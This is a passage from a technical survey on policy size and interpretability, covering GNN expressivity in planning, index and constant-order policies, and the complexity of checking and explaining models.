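The shallow network always managed to clear the block eventually, because putting random clear blocks on the table is enough to do it, but with 50 blocks it needed more than four times as many moves. In the Logistics task, most roads led only one way, so the agent often could not undo a wrong turn. A policy that is too small for its task may therefore waste moves in one domain and fail completely in another, depending on whether the agent can undo its mistakes.

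### What two variables can express

Some relational networks have a limitation that neither more layers nor more neurons can remove. Researchers describe it with a logic called C₂, which can count but has only two variables, x and y, which it can reuse. C₂ can express "some block x is not on the block y where it belongs", or "at least five blocks are clear". If the domain only gives the shapes of keys and locks, C₂ can't express that a key fits a lock, because the formula would need three variables, for the key, the lock and the shape they share.

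A graph neural network (GNN) stores a vector for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it with messages from neighbouring nodes. If two nodes start with the same vector and receive the same messages in every round, their vectors stay identical. Earlier researchers had proved that if no C₂ formula can tell two graphs apart, then no standard GNN can either. This limit on GNN policies is unconditional, like the limit on computing parity with small constant-depth circuits, but even an exponentially large GNN cannot overcome it.

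Simon Ståhlberg, Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner used this link to explain which domains their relational GNNs (R-GNNs) could learn. In an R-GNN, messages travel along facts, so on(a, b) sends one message to a and another to b. Chen (2025) disputes the explanation in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* with a small counterexample. It has two objects, a and b, and one relation, q, and the goal is q(a, b) and q(b, a). It compares a state where q(a, a) and q(b, b) hold, which is two actions from the goal, with a state where the goal already holds.

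A C₂ formula can tell these states apart by testing whether some goal fact is still missing, but an R-GNN cannot. Since a and b look alike, each object receives the same messages in both states, and those messages don't show whether a fact and a goal involve the same pair. Chen tried 100,000 random sets of weights, and the network's outputs for the two states always differed by less than 1 percent. He also trained the network directly on these two states, whose correct values are 2 and 0. The average error never fell below 1, the same error a network gets if it outputs 1 for both.

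The same thing can happen in the blocks world. Drexler and colleagues give an example identical to the four-block deadlock above. They apply a colouring procedure that distinguishes exactly as much as a GNN can to a graph of the state and the goal. The procedure can't distinguish the deadlocked arrangement, which is three moves from the goal, from the finished one.

The problem in these examples comes from how the network receives the state, not from C₂. Drexler and colleagues could remove it in the blocks world by marking each goal fact as true or false in the current state. Chen recommends an older type of graph in which the link between two objects carries all the facts and goals about that pair, so a GNN can compare them.

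Other domains do seem to need a third variable. Drexler and colleagues examined 18 domains and variants, looking for pairs of states that the colouring procedure fails to distinguish. They found none in 11. In Barman (mixing cocktails), Grid, Logistics and Satellite, the procedure failed to distinguish some states with different distances to the goal, even when the goal facts were marked. In one Logistics example, two packages are in two trucks. The agent needs two actions to unload them if each is in the right truck, but eight actions to reach the goal if they are in each other's trucks.

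A stronger procedure, corresponding to logic with three variables (C₃), separated all states in all 18 domains. These tests covered only small instances, so finding no conflict doesn't prove that two variables are enough. Rovers, for example, showed no conflicts, although earlier work had concluded that it needs three variables. A conflict rules out only a network that computes the exact distance to the goal, so a good policy might still exist.

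### Learning policies with a third variable

A network can be given a third variable by storing a vector for every triple of objects, but 50 objects make 125,000 triples, and the number of messages grows with the fourth power of the number of objects. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) proposes R-GNN[t], a network that uses less memory and computation. It stores vectors only for pairs, but adds artificial facts that connect the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c). With t = 1, it adds such a fact only if a and b occur together in some true fact, and so do b and c. Larger values of t allow longer chains. The paper also proves that, for any finite set of relations built by chaining others in this way, some R-GNN[t] can compute all of them.

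A robot that has to cross a grid with obstacles illustrates the difference. The domain describes each cell by two coordinates, which are separate objects. To compute distances around obstacles, the cell (x, y) has to exchange information with its neighbour (x, y′), which involves the three objects x, y and y′. A plain R-GNN can only estimate the distance as if there were no obstacles. It solved 60 percent of the test grids, while R-GNN[1] solved all of them.

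In the main experiments, each network trained for 12 hours to predict the distance to the goal in small instances and was then tested on larger ones. The blocks-world tests had up to 20 blocks, and the Logistics tests had 15 to 19 cities, compared with at most five in training. The results below show the share of test instances that each policy solved.

| Domain | R-GNN | R-GNN[1] |
|---|---|---|
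| Blocks world, several towers | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper | 100% | 61% |
| Logistics | 50% | 100% |
| Grid with keys and locks | 45% | 75% |
| Rovers | 45% | 70% |
| Visiting all cells, with coordinates | 25% | 100% |

The plain R-GNN solved every blocks-world test even though it cannot recognise some finished arrangements, so the confusing cases seem to be rare in practice. A policy with a perfect success rate can still be inefficient. In a domain with robot vacuum cleaners, both networks solved every instance, but the plain R-GNN took 215 steps on average and R-GNN[1] took 9. The agent also remembered which states it had visited, and at each step it moved to the unvisited state with the lowest predicted distance. This kept it from going round in circles, which it might have done if it had relied on the network alone.

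Networks did not always learn the good policies they could represent. The Edge Transformer, another network with the power of three-variable logic, solved none of the Logistics instances. R-GNN[1] did worse than the plain version in Gripper, which needs only two variables, probably because the extra messages slowed its training. A network's failure in these tests may therefore be due to its training rather than its size or vocabulary.

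Bonet and Geffner learn explicit rules instead, like the two rules for clearing a block. Earlier methods turned the task into one large logic problem that listed every state of the training instances and every candidate feature, and they could handle only a few hundred of each. The new method uses a planner to produce example plans, then selects a simple set of features that separates good steps from bad ones and guarantees that the resulting rules can't run forever. It can handle millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features.

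Because this method chooses the steps before the features, it may miss a policy that the older methods would have found. But people can inspect its rules, and when it fails, they can often see why and sometimes fix the problem. Bonet and Geffner describe neural policies, by contrast, as opaque and generally less reliable on new instances. Their candidate features usually come from a grammar with the same two-variable limit as standard GNNs. A richer grammar would remove the limit but produce many more candidates, which is one reason they wanted a method that could handle so many.

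## Environments where a simple rule is provably close to the best

The blocks-world rule can take twice as many moves as necessary. In some other environments, a simple rule is exactly optimal, or its shortfall approaches zero as the environment grows. The proofs show which features of an environment make simple rules work well.

### Exactly optimal rules

Suppose a controller has to keep a number x, such as the error in a ship's heading, close to zero. At each step it chooses a correction u. The next value is x + u plus an independent random disturbance with mean zero, and the penalty for the step is x² + u². The correction that minimises the long-run average penalty is always −0.618x, however large the disturbances are.

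To see why, suppose the expected future cost from x is px² plus a constant. The controller then minimises u² + p(x + u)², because the disturbance only adds a constant. The minimum is at u = −px/(1 + p), which is proportional to x. Apart from the constant, the total cost is then also a multiple of x², and it equals px² if p² = p + 1, so p is about 1.618.

This is a small case of the linear-quadratic regulator. With any number of variables, if the dynamics are linear and the penalty is quadratic, the best setting for each control is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables. For 100 variables and 10 controls, the policy consists of 1,000 weights, even though there are infinitely many states. If the controls have hard limits, as when a rudder can only turn so far, the optimal rule is generally no longer linear.

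In a multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly plays one of several arms, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. The chosen arm pays a reward and moves to a new state at random, while the others stay as they are. Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that the agent can maximize its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, by giving each arm a number that depends only on that arm's state and always playing the arm with the highest number. Ten arms with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but this rule needs at most 1,000 numbers.

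The number is the Gittins index. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes it as the charge per play at which an agent with only this arm would be indifferent between continuing and quitting. It is also the highest discounted average reward the agent can get from the arm by choosing when to stop. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 0 on the first play, 10 on the second and 0 after that. With γ = 0.9, stopping after two plays gives an average of 9/1.9 ≈ 4.74, so the agent should prefer this arm to one that always gives 4.

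Richard Weber's proof uses an imaginary casino that charges for each play. Each arm's charge starts at its index, and whenever the index falls below the current charge, the casino lowers the charge to match. No player can expect a profit, but a player who stays on each arm until its charge falls can expect to break even. An arm's charges never rise, and their sequence doesn't depend on when the player plays the other arms. A player who always chooses the arm with the highest charge therefore pays the largest charges first, which maximises their discounted total. No policy earns more on average than it pays in charges, and this one earns exactly that much, so it is optimal.

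In a clinical trial, each treatment can be modeled as an arm whose state is the numbers of successes and failures so far. According to *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015), computing the indices for a horizon of T takes about (T − 1)(T − 2)/2 calculations, or 4,851 for T = 100. The optimality theorem requires independent arms, but *The Gittins Index* (2025) notes that the index also gives strong policies in various problems the theorem doesn't cover.

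### Restless bandits

Peter Whittle used the term "restless" for bandit arms that change even while idle, as machines wear out even when nobody inspects them. In his problem, the agent activates m of n arms at each step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy for such problems is PSPACE-hard.

Whittle's solution starts from an easier problem, in which the agent has to activate m arms only on average. *On learning Whittle index policy for restless bandits with scalable regret* (2022) explains that this lets the agent decide about each arm separately. The agent pays a fixed charge per activation and activates an arm only if doing so is worth the charge. An arm's Whittle index is the charge at which activating and idling are equally good. The rule for the original problem is to activate the m arms with the highest indices. According to *Markovian restless bandits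 and index policies* (2026), the Whittle index equals the Gittins index for arms that don't change while idle.

The rule is meaningful only if the arms are indexable, which means that raising the charge never makes activation the better choice in a state where idling was better. Whittle conjectured that indexability would make the rule asymptotically optimal, meaning that the average reward per arm would approach the best possible as n grows with m/n fixed. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017) recounts that Weber and Weiss found counterexamples in 1990 but also proved the result under stronger conditions. The main extra condition is that, in the limit of many arms, the share of arms in each state settles under the rule instead of cycling. *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* (2016) extends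 the result to populations that change over time, and gives other fixed priority orders that work for some non-indexable arms.

The rule works because random fluctuations matter less in a large population. Suppose the solution to the easier problem activates each arm with probability 0.2, independently of the others. It activates about 20 of 100 arms, give or take 4, or about 2,000 of 10,000 arms, give or take 40. With 10,000 arms, requiring exactly 2,000 activations therefore changes only a small share of the decisions.

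This doesn't conflict with the PSPACE-hardness result. The theorem assumes a fixed number of arm types, so adding arms only adds copies. Only the number of arms of each type in each state matters, and the number of possible combinations of these counts grows only polynomially with n. A family of hard problems needs a growing number of arm types or arm states.

### Ordering the same amount every week

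A shop orders stock that arrives L weeks later. If the shelf is empty, customers buy elsewhere. Each item left at the end of a week costs the shop h, and each lost sale costs p. The optimal order depends on the shop's current stock and all L orders on the way. *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* (Goldberg, Katz-Rogozhnikov and colleagues, 2012) cites a case with L = 4 that has 228,581 states, and the number of states grows exponentially with L.

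They proved that as L grows, a shop can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost by ordering the same amount every week. This policy is a single number and ignores the stock completely. Xin and Goldberg (2014), in *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time*, showed that over an infinite horizon the gap shrinks exponentially:

cost of the best constant order / lowest possible cost ≤ 1 + A × bᴸ⁺¹

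Here A and b depend on the demand and on the ratio of p to h, and b is below 1.

The proof compares the optimal policy with a constant order of the same average size. The shop places the orders that arrive over the next L weeks before it sees those weeks' demand, so the orders can't depend on that demand. Future stock is a convex function of these orders, so, by Jensen's inequality, replacing each order with the average can't increase the expected stock. Lost sales stay the same in the long run, because they equal average demand minus average deliveries. The optimal policy therefore costs at least as much as some constant order does L weeks after starting with an empty shelf. Under a constant order, the expected stock approaches its long-run level exponentially fast, so for large L the long-run cost is hardly any higher than the cost after L weeks.

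The table shows the guarantees that Xin and Goldberg's formulas give for exponentially distributed demand and h = 1. The last four columns show the most that the constant order can cost, as a multiple of the optimal cost.

| Penalty p | Demand lost under the rule | L = 4 | L = 10 | L = 30 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 1.89 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 33% | 3.99 | 2.62 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
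| 9 | 23% | 6.77 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.15 |
| 39 | 11% | 27.60 | 14.86 | 7.62 | 3.81 |

The guarantee is strongest where a lost sale costs so little that the shop turns away much of its demand, which is unusual. But the rule can do much better than its guarantee. In Paul Zipkin's experiments with L = 4, it never cost more than twice the optimum, and in 38 percent of cases it cost at most 1.12 times the optimum. When lost sales are very expensive, a different simple rule, keeping the total of stock and outstanding orders at a fixed level, is nearly optimal.

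### Short lists of strategies in games

A good policy against an opponent may have to be unpredictable. Suppose one player hides a coin in one of 1,000 boxes and the other opens one box. The hider does best to use all the boxes equally, and then loses with probability 0.001. A hider who uses only ten boxes equally loses with probability at most 0.1, so ten boxes are enough if an additional risk of 0.1 is acceptable.

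A pure strategy makes a fixed choice, such as one box, and a mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies at random. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has n pure strategies, a player can get within ε of the best guaranteed result by choosing uniformly from a list of k pure strategies, provided that

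k ≥ ln(n) / (2ε²).

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, a list of 346 is enough, and for n = 1,000,000, a list of 691.

The proof draws the list at random from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any one reply by the opponent, the list's average result falls short of the guaranteed result by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²), which is about 0.00099 for k = 346. Over all 1,000 replies, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so at least one list falls short by less than ε against every reply.

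Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, extended the argument to two-player games in which both may gain or lose. They showed that if each player has n strategies, there is always a pair of mixed strategies with lists of length 12 ln(n)/ε² from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, each list has 8,290 entries, and the lists are not shorter than the full set of strategies until n exceeds about 11,200. If both players agree not to switch, lists of length 5/ε² = 500 can give them nearly their equilibrium payoffs, however large n is. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*, note that two strategies each are enough for ε = 0.5, but any smaller ε can require more than log n strategies.

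The fixed margin of ε matters. The hider with ten boxes loses a hundred times as often as necessary, and would need 910 boxes to stay within 10 percent of the smallest possible risk. For relative margins like this, *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves a lower bound within a constant factor of Lipton and Young's upper bound.

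These theorems also don't limit the size of each pure strategy, which in a game with many moves is a complete deterministic policy and may be enormous. The list of pure strategies can also be long. If the opponent can choose any of Ginsberg's universal plans for 20 sensors, ln(n) is about 727,000, and the formula gives 36 million entries for ε = 0.1. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) adapts the sampling argument to sequential games, with a bound that depends on how many final sequences of moves a single opposing strategy can include.

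### Many nearly equal models

The statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. The Rashomon set consists of all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that this set is often so large that it probably contains a simple model.

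Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, first treat simple models as a random sample of complex ones. If 1 percent of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 will almost certainly include a good one. They acknowledge that this is artificial, because simple models aren't chosen at random. Their main theorem instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that similar models have similar errors. The set of good models, called the Rashomon set, then contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of a certain size that fit inside it.

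The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that the best complex model has a simple neighbour with almost the same error. Under that assumption, a good simple model exists however small the Rashomon set is. A large set only shows that there are many good simple models. The assumption fails for the parity of 20 bits, because no small tree that tests single bits is close to the right answer.

Noise can enlarge the set of models that perform close to the best by making models' error rates more similar. If chance reverses a quarter of all outcomes, a model with no errors now has an error rate of 25 percent, and a model with an error rate of 10 percent now has one of 30 percent. The gap between them falls from ten percentage points to five. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe another effect in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Noise makes complex models overfit, so analysts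 switch to simpler classes of models, in which a larger share of the models are good.

The researchers proved parts of this argument. Random errors in the outcomes increase the variance of a model's loss, and under certain assumptions the share of good trees is larger among shallow trees than among deeper ones. For ridge regression, a form of linear prediction, they proved that noise in the inputs increases the share of good models. The evidence for a general link between noise and the size of the Rashomon set is mostly experimental. In 12 data sets, the number of good trees rose on average as the researchers reversed up to 25 percent of the outcomes.

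In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give the example of predicting who will default on a loan, using 23 features of people's credit histories. Seven methods were right between 70 and 74 percent of the time. An eight-layer neural network and a decision tree with seven leaves both reached 72 percent, and the most accurate model was one they consider interpretable. They conclude that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends trying many standard methods first, since similar results suggest that a simple model may do as well.

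Rudin and colleagues limit their claim to noisy tabular data. They point out that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the outcomes without noise. A policy that has to solve hard logical problems is in this situation.

The argument carries over most directly to one-step decisions, because over many steps a small error rate can cause a large loss. If a single mistake ruins an episode of 100 steps, a policy that is wrong 1 percent of the time fails in 63 percent of episodes. Chance events that override the agent's actions can bring the returns of different policies closer together, but zero-mean noise in the rewards can't reduce the interpretability tax, because it leaves every expected return unchanged.

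Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) write in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that nobody had previously extended the effect to sequential decisions. They define it as policies that behave identically but differ internally, for example in which features they rely on most. Finding several networks that meet this definition gives no reason to expect a simple policy with nearly the same return.

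### When mistakes fade and when they don't

In the control, inventory and restless-bandit problems, a single wrong action has a small or short-lived effect. The ship's heading controller removes 62 percent of any error at each step, leaving less than 0.01 percent after ten steps. Once the shop's shelf is empty, earlier surpluses no longer matter. Among 10,000 restless arms, one wrong activation directly affects one arm. The arms interact only because the agent can activate a limited number at once, so a single charge can almost coordinate them.

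Mistakes do much more damage in the environments that Allender and colleagues built from Arthur–Merlin games, where one wrong bit from Merlin can lose the whole game. Arthur's repeated coin flips add plenty of noise, but it has the opposite effect from random demand. Demand arrives after the shop has ordered, so it makes the shop's earlier information less useful. Arthur flips his coins before Merlin replies, and the right reply depends on them, so they increase the number of situations that a good policy must handle.

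An environment can lack a good simple policy even if its return averages over many small decisions. In the answer-key environment, each of the million situations contributes only a millionth of the return, but a good policy still has to be large because the right actions are unrelated. An environment can also lack a good simple policy when mistakes have no lasting effect. The factoring task ends after one answer, but it probably has no good compact policy.

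## What it costs to make a policy checkable

An engineer who has to approve a controller may accept a large one if a computer can answer questions about it. Suppose a valve's controller reads hundreds of sensors and switches, and the engineer wants to know whether it could ever open the valve during maintenance. Tests on a few thousand readings can't settle this, because the answer depends on every combination that might occur. Some ways of writing a policy make such questions easy to answer, but the policy can then take up much more space than it would as an ordinary program.

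### One question or many

Suppose a policy either acts (1) or doesn't (0), and the engineer only wants to check whether it ever acts. Making this checkable adds almost nothing to the policy's size. The designer can write every policy either as the words "never act" or as a circuit together with one state in which it acts, which anyone can confirm by running the circuit once on that state. Finding the state may take exponential time, but the designer only has to do it once. Qiu, Li and colleagues prove a similar result for logical formulas in *Knowledge Compilation Meets Logical Separability*. They describe a language that contains a polynomial-size equivalent of every formula and allows a fast test of whether a formula can be true.

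A designer who knows a safety rule in advance can also easily make it checkable. If the controller never opens the valve during maintenance, the designer can put a test in front of it: "if the maintenance switch is on, keep the valve closed; otherwise, run the controller." The test doesn't change the behaviour, so it doesn't reduce return, and anyone can see that the rule holds.

Checking a policy becomes difficult when the engineer can choose from a huge number of questions after the policy is finished. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) considers questions that fix some of the readings, such as "can it act when switch 3 is on and sensor 8 reads 0?" *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (Kautz and Selman, 1996) proves that no compact form can always make these questions easy to answer unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

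Suppose a policy's input is a state containing n facts, each true or false, and one switch for every possible clause that joins three facts with "or", where any of the facts can be negated, as in "x or y or not z". There are (2n)³ such clauses if we count different orders and repetitions, so ten facts give a state of 8,010 bits. The agent decides once whether to act and earns 1 if its decision is correct. Acting is correct if the facts satisfy every clause whose switch is on. Otherwise, not acting is correct.

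The optimal policy is easy to write and to follow. It goes through the active clauses and acts if all of them are true, which takes about 32,000 gates for ten facts. But if we switch on only the clauses of any 3-SAT formula, asking whether the policy can ever act is the same as asking whether some setting of the variables satisfies the formula.

Suppose that, for every n, this policy had a polynomial-size form in a language that lets a computer answer such questions in polynomial time. We could build the form and the answering procedure into a single circuit that takes the switch settings as input and outputs whether the formula is satisfiable. One such circuit for each n would put NP in P/poly, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This holds however long the designer spent looking for the form. Kautz and Selman also prove a converse in their setting, that compact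 forms permitting fast answers always exist if NP is in P/poly.

Each action here is easy to compute, unlike in Liberatore's environment, which used the same formulas but made choosing the action hard. Only questions about many states at once are hard. For infinitely many n, every compact description of the optimal policy is opaque with respect to some of these questions, even though a patient person could apply the policy by hand.

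The same thing happens with a rule that only requires multiplication. Suppose the state shows three whole numbers, and the agent acts if the first two are greater than 1 and their product is the third. To factor a large number, we could fix it as the third number and ask whether the agent can act when the first binary digit of the first number is 1. We would set that digit to 1 if it can and 0 if it can't, then repeat with the next digit until we had a complete factor. A compact form of the policy that let us answer these questions quickly would therefore give small circuits for factoring, which would break some widely used encryption.

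### Policies that are only nearly optimal

The proof requires a policy that is right in every state. In the clause environment, the much simpler policy "never act" is right in almost every state, and every question about it is trivial. Whatever the facts are, exactly n of the possible clause parts are false. A clause is false only if all three of its parts are false, so exactly n³ clauses are false. Acting is correct only if the switches for all of these clauses are off. If the switches are set by fair coin flips, this has probability 2 to the power −n³, or about 10⁻³⁰¹ for ten facts.

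If we raised the reward for acting correctly until half of the total return came from these rare states, "never act" would earn only half of the maximum. But the proof would still fail for a policy within ten percent of the best, because such a policy could be wrong about any formula that contributes less than a tenth of the return. At most nine formulas can each contribute more than a tenth, and a policy could list the answers for those.

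The proof does work if the policy must earn 90 percent of the best return from each starting state separately, as in the theorem of Allender and colleagues. Each decision earns either 1 or 0, so the policy must then be right everywhere. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves more generally that if the loss allowed in each state is smaller than the smallest gap between a best action and a worse one, the acceptable actions are exactly the optimal ones.

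A nearly optimal policy may still lack a compact checkable form. In the parity task, even a decision tree that is right only 90 percent of the time has to be enormous. But a small diagram whose branches can rejoin can be right every time, and it allows fast answers to the same questions. The size of a checkable policy therefore depends heavily on which checkable form the designer uses.

### A map of checkable forms

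Knowledge compilation translates information into a form that takes longer to prepare but makes later questions fast to answer. Marquis (2015) gives the example of a website where customers configure a car. The catalogue of possible cars stays fixed, and the site has to report at once whether a customer's choices are compatible. When an engineer checks a policy, the policy corresponds to the catalogue and the engineer's questions correspond to the customer's choices.

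Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen forms by their size and by which questions each makes easy to answer. They start with circuits of AND and OR gates in which only the inputs can be negated, then add restrictions one at a time.

In a decomposable circuit, the parts that feed an AND gate have no variables in common. The gate can then output 1 if and only if each part can, so a computer needs only one pass through the circuit to find out whether the policy ever acts. Without this property, the check can fail. In "x and not x", for example, each part can be true, but they can't both be true at once. In a deterministic circuit, no two parts that feed an OR gate can be true at the same time. If a circuit has both properties, a computer can count the states in which the policy acts by multiplying at AND gates and adding at OR gates, with an adjustment for variables that don't appear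 in a part.

A decision diagram tests one variable at each node. It is free if no path tests the same variable twice, and ordered if all paths also test the variables in the same order. In the table, "no" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

| Form of the policy | With some readings fixed, can it act? | With some readings fixed, must it act? | In how many states does it act? | Do two policies always agree? |
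|---|---|---|---|---|
| general circuit | no | no | no | no |
| decomposable circuit | yes | no | no | no |
| decomposable and deterministic circuit | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| free decision diagram | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| ordered decision diagram | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last column matters when an engineer wants to know whether a software update has changed a controller's behaviour.

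Each form in the table is less succinct than the one above it, meaning some functions have a polynomial-size description in the upper form but not in the lower one. The proofs for the first two steps down assume that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, while the other proofs need no unproved assumption. A larger form doesn't always make more questions easier to answer. For example, free diagrams can be much larger than deterministic decomposable circuits, but they make none of these questions easier.

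Multiplication gives a well-known unconditional bound. In 1991, Randal Bryant proved that an ordered diagram for the middle binary digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers must grow at least roughly as fast as 1.09ⁿ, whatever the order of the tests. Long multiplication needs a number of gates proportional to only n², so a policy whose correct action is that middle digit has a small circuit but no small ordered diagram. The bound is only about 250 nodes for 64-digit numbers, but about four billion for 256-digit ones. It doesn't rule out smaller diagrams that make some mistakes.

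A form that is easy to check may be hard to read. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages that people can read and write from languages designed for fast answers. A list of clauses that must all hold, like the policy in the clause environment, is popular but doesn't permit a fast test of whether the policy can act. Forms that are both small and fast to query are often unsuitable for people to read. Michie's human window concerned what a person can remember and calculate, but here a computer does the checking, and the engineer only needs to trust the method.

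### Questions about single decisions

People affected by a decision often ask why the system made it, rather than how the system behaves in general. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. One of these, the perceptron, is a linear rule that adds up weighted inputs and acts if the total reaches a threshold.

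| Question | Free decision diagram | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many states lead to acting? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

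A problem is in NP if its "yes" answers have short proofs, and in coNP if its "no" answers do. Σ₂ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and #P contains problems whose answer is the number of solutions.

Finding the fewest input changes that flip a perceptron's decision is easy because each input contributes independently to the total. We start with the input whose change moves the total furthest towards the other side of the threshold, then take the next largest, and so on until the decision flips. Counting the input combinations on either side of the threshold is hard because there can be an enormous number of them, and no simple rule gives that number.

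Under standard assumptions, all four questions are harder to answer about neural networks than about diagrams, and the first three are also harder to answer about neural networks than about perceptrons. Neither diagrams nor perceptrons are easier for every question, so an engineer choosing between them has to know which questions matter. Barceló and colleagues also prove, with a finer measure of complexity, that some questions are harder to answer about deep networks than about shallow ones. They don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds a similar difference for questions about how much of an input could change without affecting the decision.

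These results give the checking time relative to the size of each model, and equivalent models can differ greatly in size. A decision tree is a special kind of free diagram, so methods for checking free diagrams also work on trees. But the tree for parity is exponentially larger than a two-layer network that computes the same function, so even a method that takes time proportional to the tree's size can be slow. We therefore can't conclude from the table that converting a network into a tree makes it easier to check.

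Some questions are much easier to answer when the policy is a tree of moderate size. Simas studies when an engineer can remove a sensor without changing any of a system's decisions. If the system is a circuit, checking this for even one sensor is coNP-complete. In a tree, each leaf covers a range of values for each sensor. Removing a sensor causes a conflict if two leaves with different decisions overlap on all the remaining sensors, so a computer can check whether the sensor is removable by comparing the leaves in pairs.

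Simas applied this to a tree that recognises handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every decision. Reproducing every decision on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of values required 15 blocks. Comparing the tree's leaves established this without running the tree on every combination. Many of those combinations may never appear in a real image, so the engineer has to decide which inputs the guarantee should cover.

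### Finding the important part of a network

Some researchers try to understand a neural network by finding a small part of it that produces a particular behaviour. They call this part a circuit, although it consists of neurons instead of logic gates. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to find these circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of network that also forms part of the transformers behind large language models.

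A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when we remove all the others. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons is NP-complete if the circuit only has to work for one given input. If it has to work for every input, the problem is Σ₂-complete. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues rule out several kinds of efficient approximation for the smallest circuit. For a single input, researchers can translate the problem into satisfiability and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

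An easier task is to find a circuit in which at least one known neuron is essential, though others may be unnecessary. For a single input, we can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components whose absence has little effect, is well suited to this task but unlikely to find the smallest circuit. This could explain why the circuits researchers find often contain unnecessary parts, and why a circuit that matches the network on test inputs can fail on others.

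*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuit found by one discovery method can change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. The paper seeks guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the data used to find it. It also describes concurrent work by Hadad and colleagues, who use network verification to certify that a fixed circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input. Such guarantees avoid some of the difficulty by covering limited changes instead of every possible input.

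### Programs that hide how they work

A network is usually hard to read because nobody designed it to be readable, but a programmer can also make a program unreadable on purpose. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand, as in the earlier example of the encrypted answer key. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues study a very strong version, which they call a virtual black box. Someone who has the rewritten program should learn nothing more from its text than they could by running it on inputs of their choice.

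"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" proves that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that its text reveals only what its inputs and outputs do. The proof uses a program that contains a secret password and a secret reply. If it receives the password, it returns the reply. If it receives another program, it runs that program on the password and reports whether the result is the secret reply. Anyone who has the program's text, however scrambled, can feed the program to itself and get the answer "yes". Someone who can only send it inputs would have to guess a secret to get that answer. So the text of any program that computes this function reveals something that its inputs and outputs don't.

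People may still be unable to understand some programs for such a function, because the text may reveal only one contrived fact. Obfuscation also doesn't show that good policies have to be unreadable, because the obfuscator starts with an ordinary program. If that program was readable, a readable policy with the same return already exists. In the clause environment, by contrast, the hard questions remain hard for every compact program that computes the optimal policy.

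### Checking a particular policy

An engineer usually has to check one policy or a few, instead of an infinite family. Marquis points out that results about a whole problem can be too coarse for this purpose, because an application involves only particular instances. A translation may be very useful for those instances even if it can't guarantee a compact result for every input.

Kautz and Selman tested a method that doesn't require an exact translation. Applied to a policy, it means preparing two simpler ones. A cautious version acts only in states where the original acts, and a permissive version acts wherever the original does and may act in other states too. An engineer can use them to check whether the original can act when certain readings are fixed. If the permissive version can't act, neither can the original, and if the cautious version can, so can the original. When neither version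 settles the question, the engineer has to analyse the original policy. The original still makes all the decisions, so the method doesn't reduce the return.

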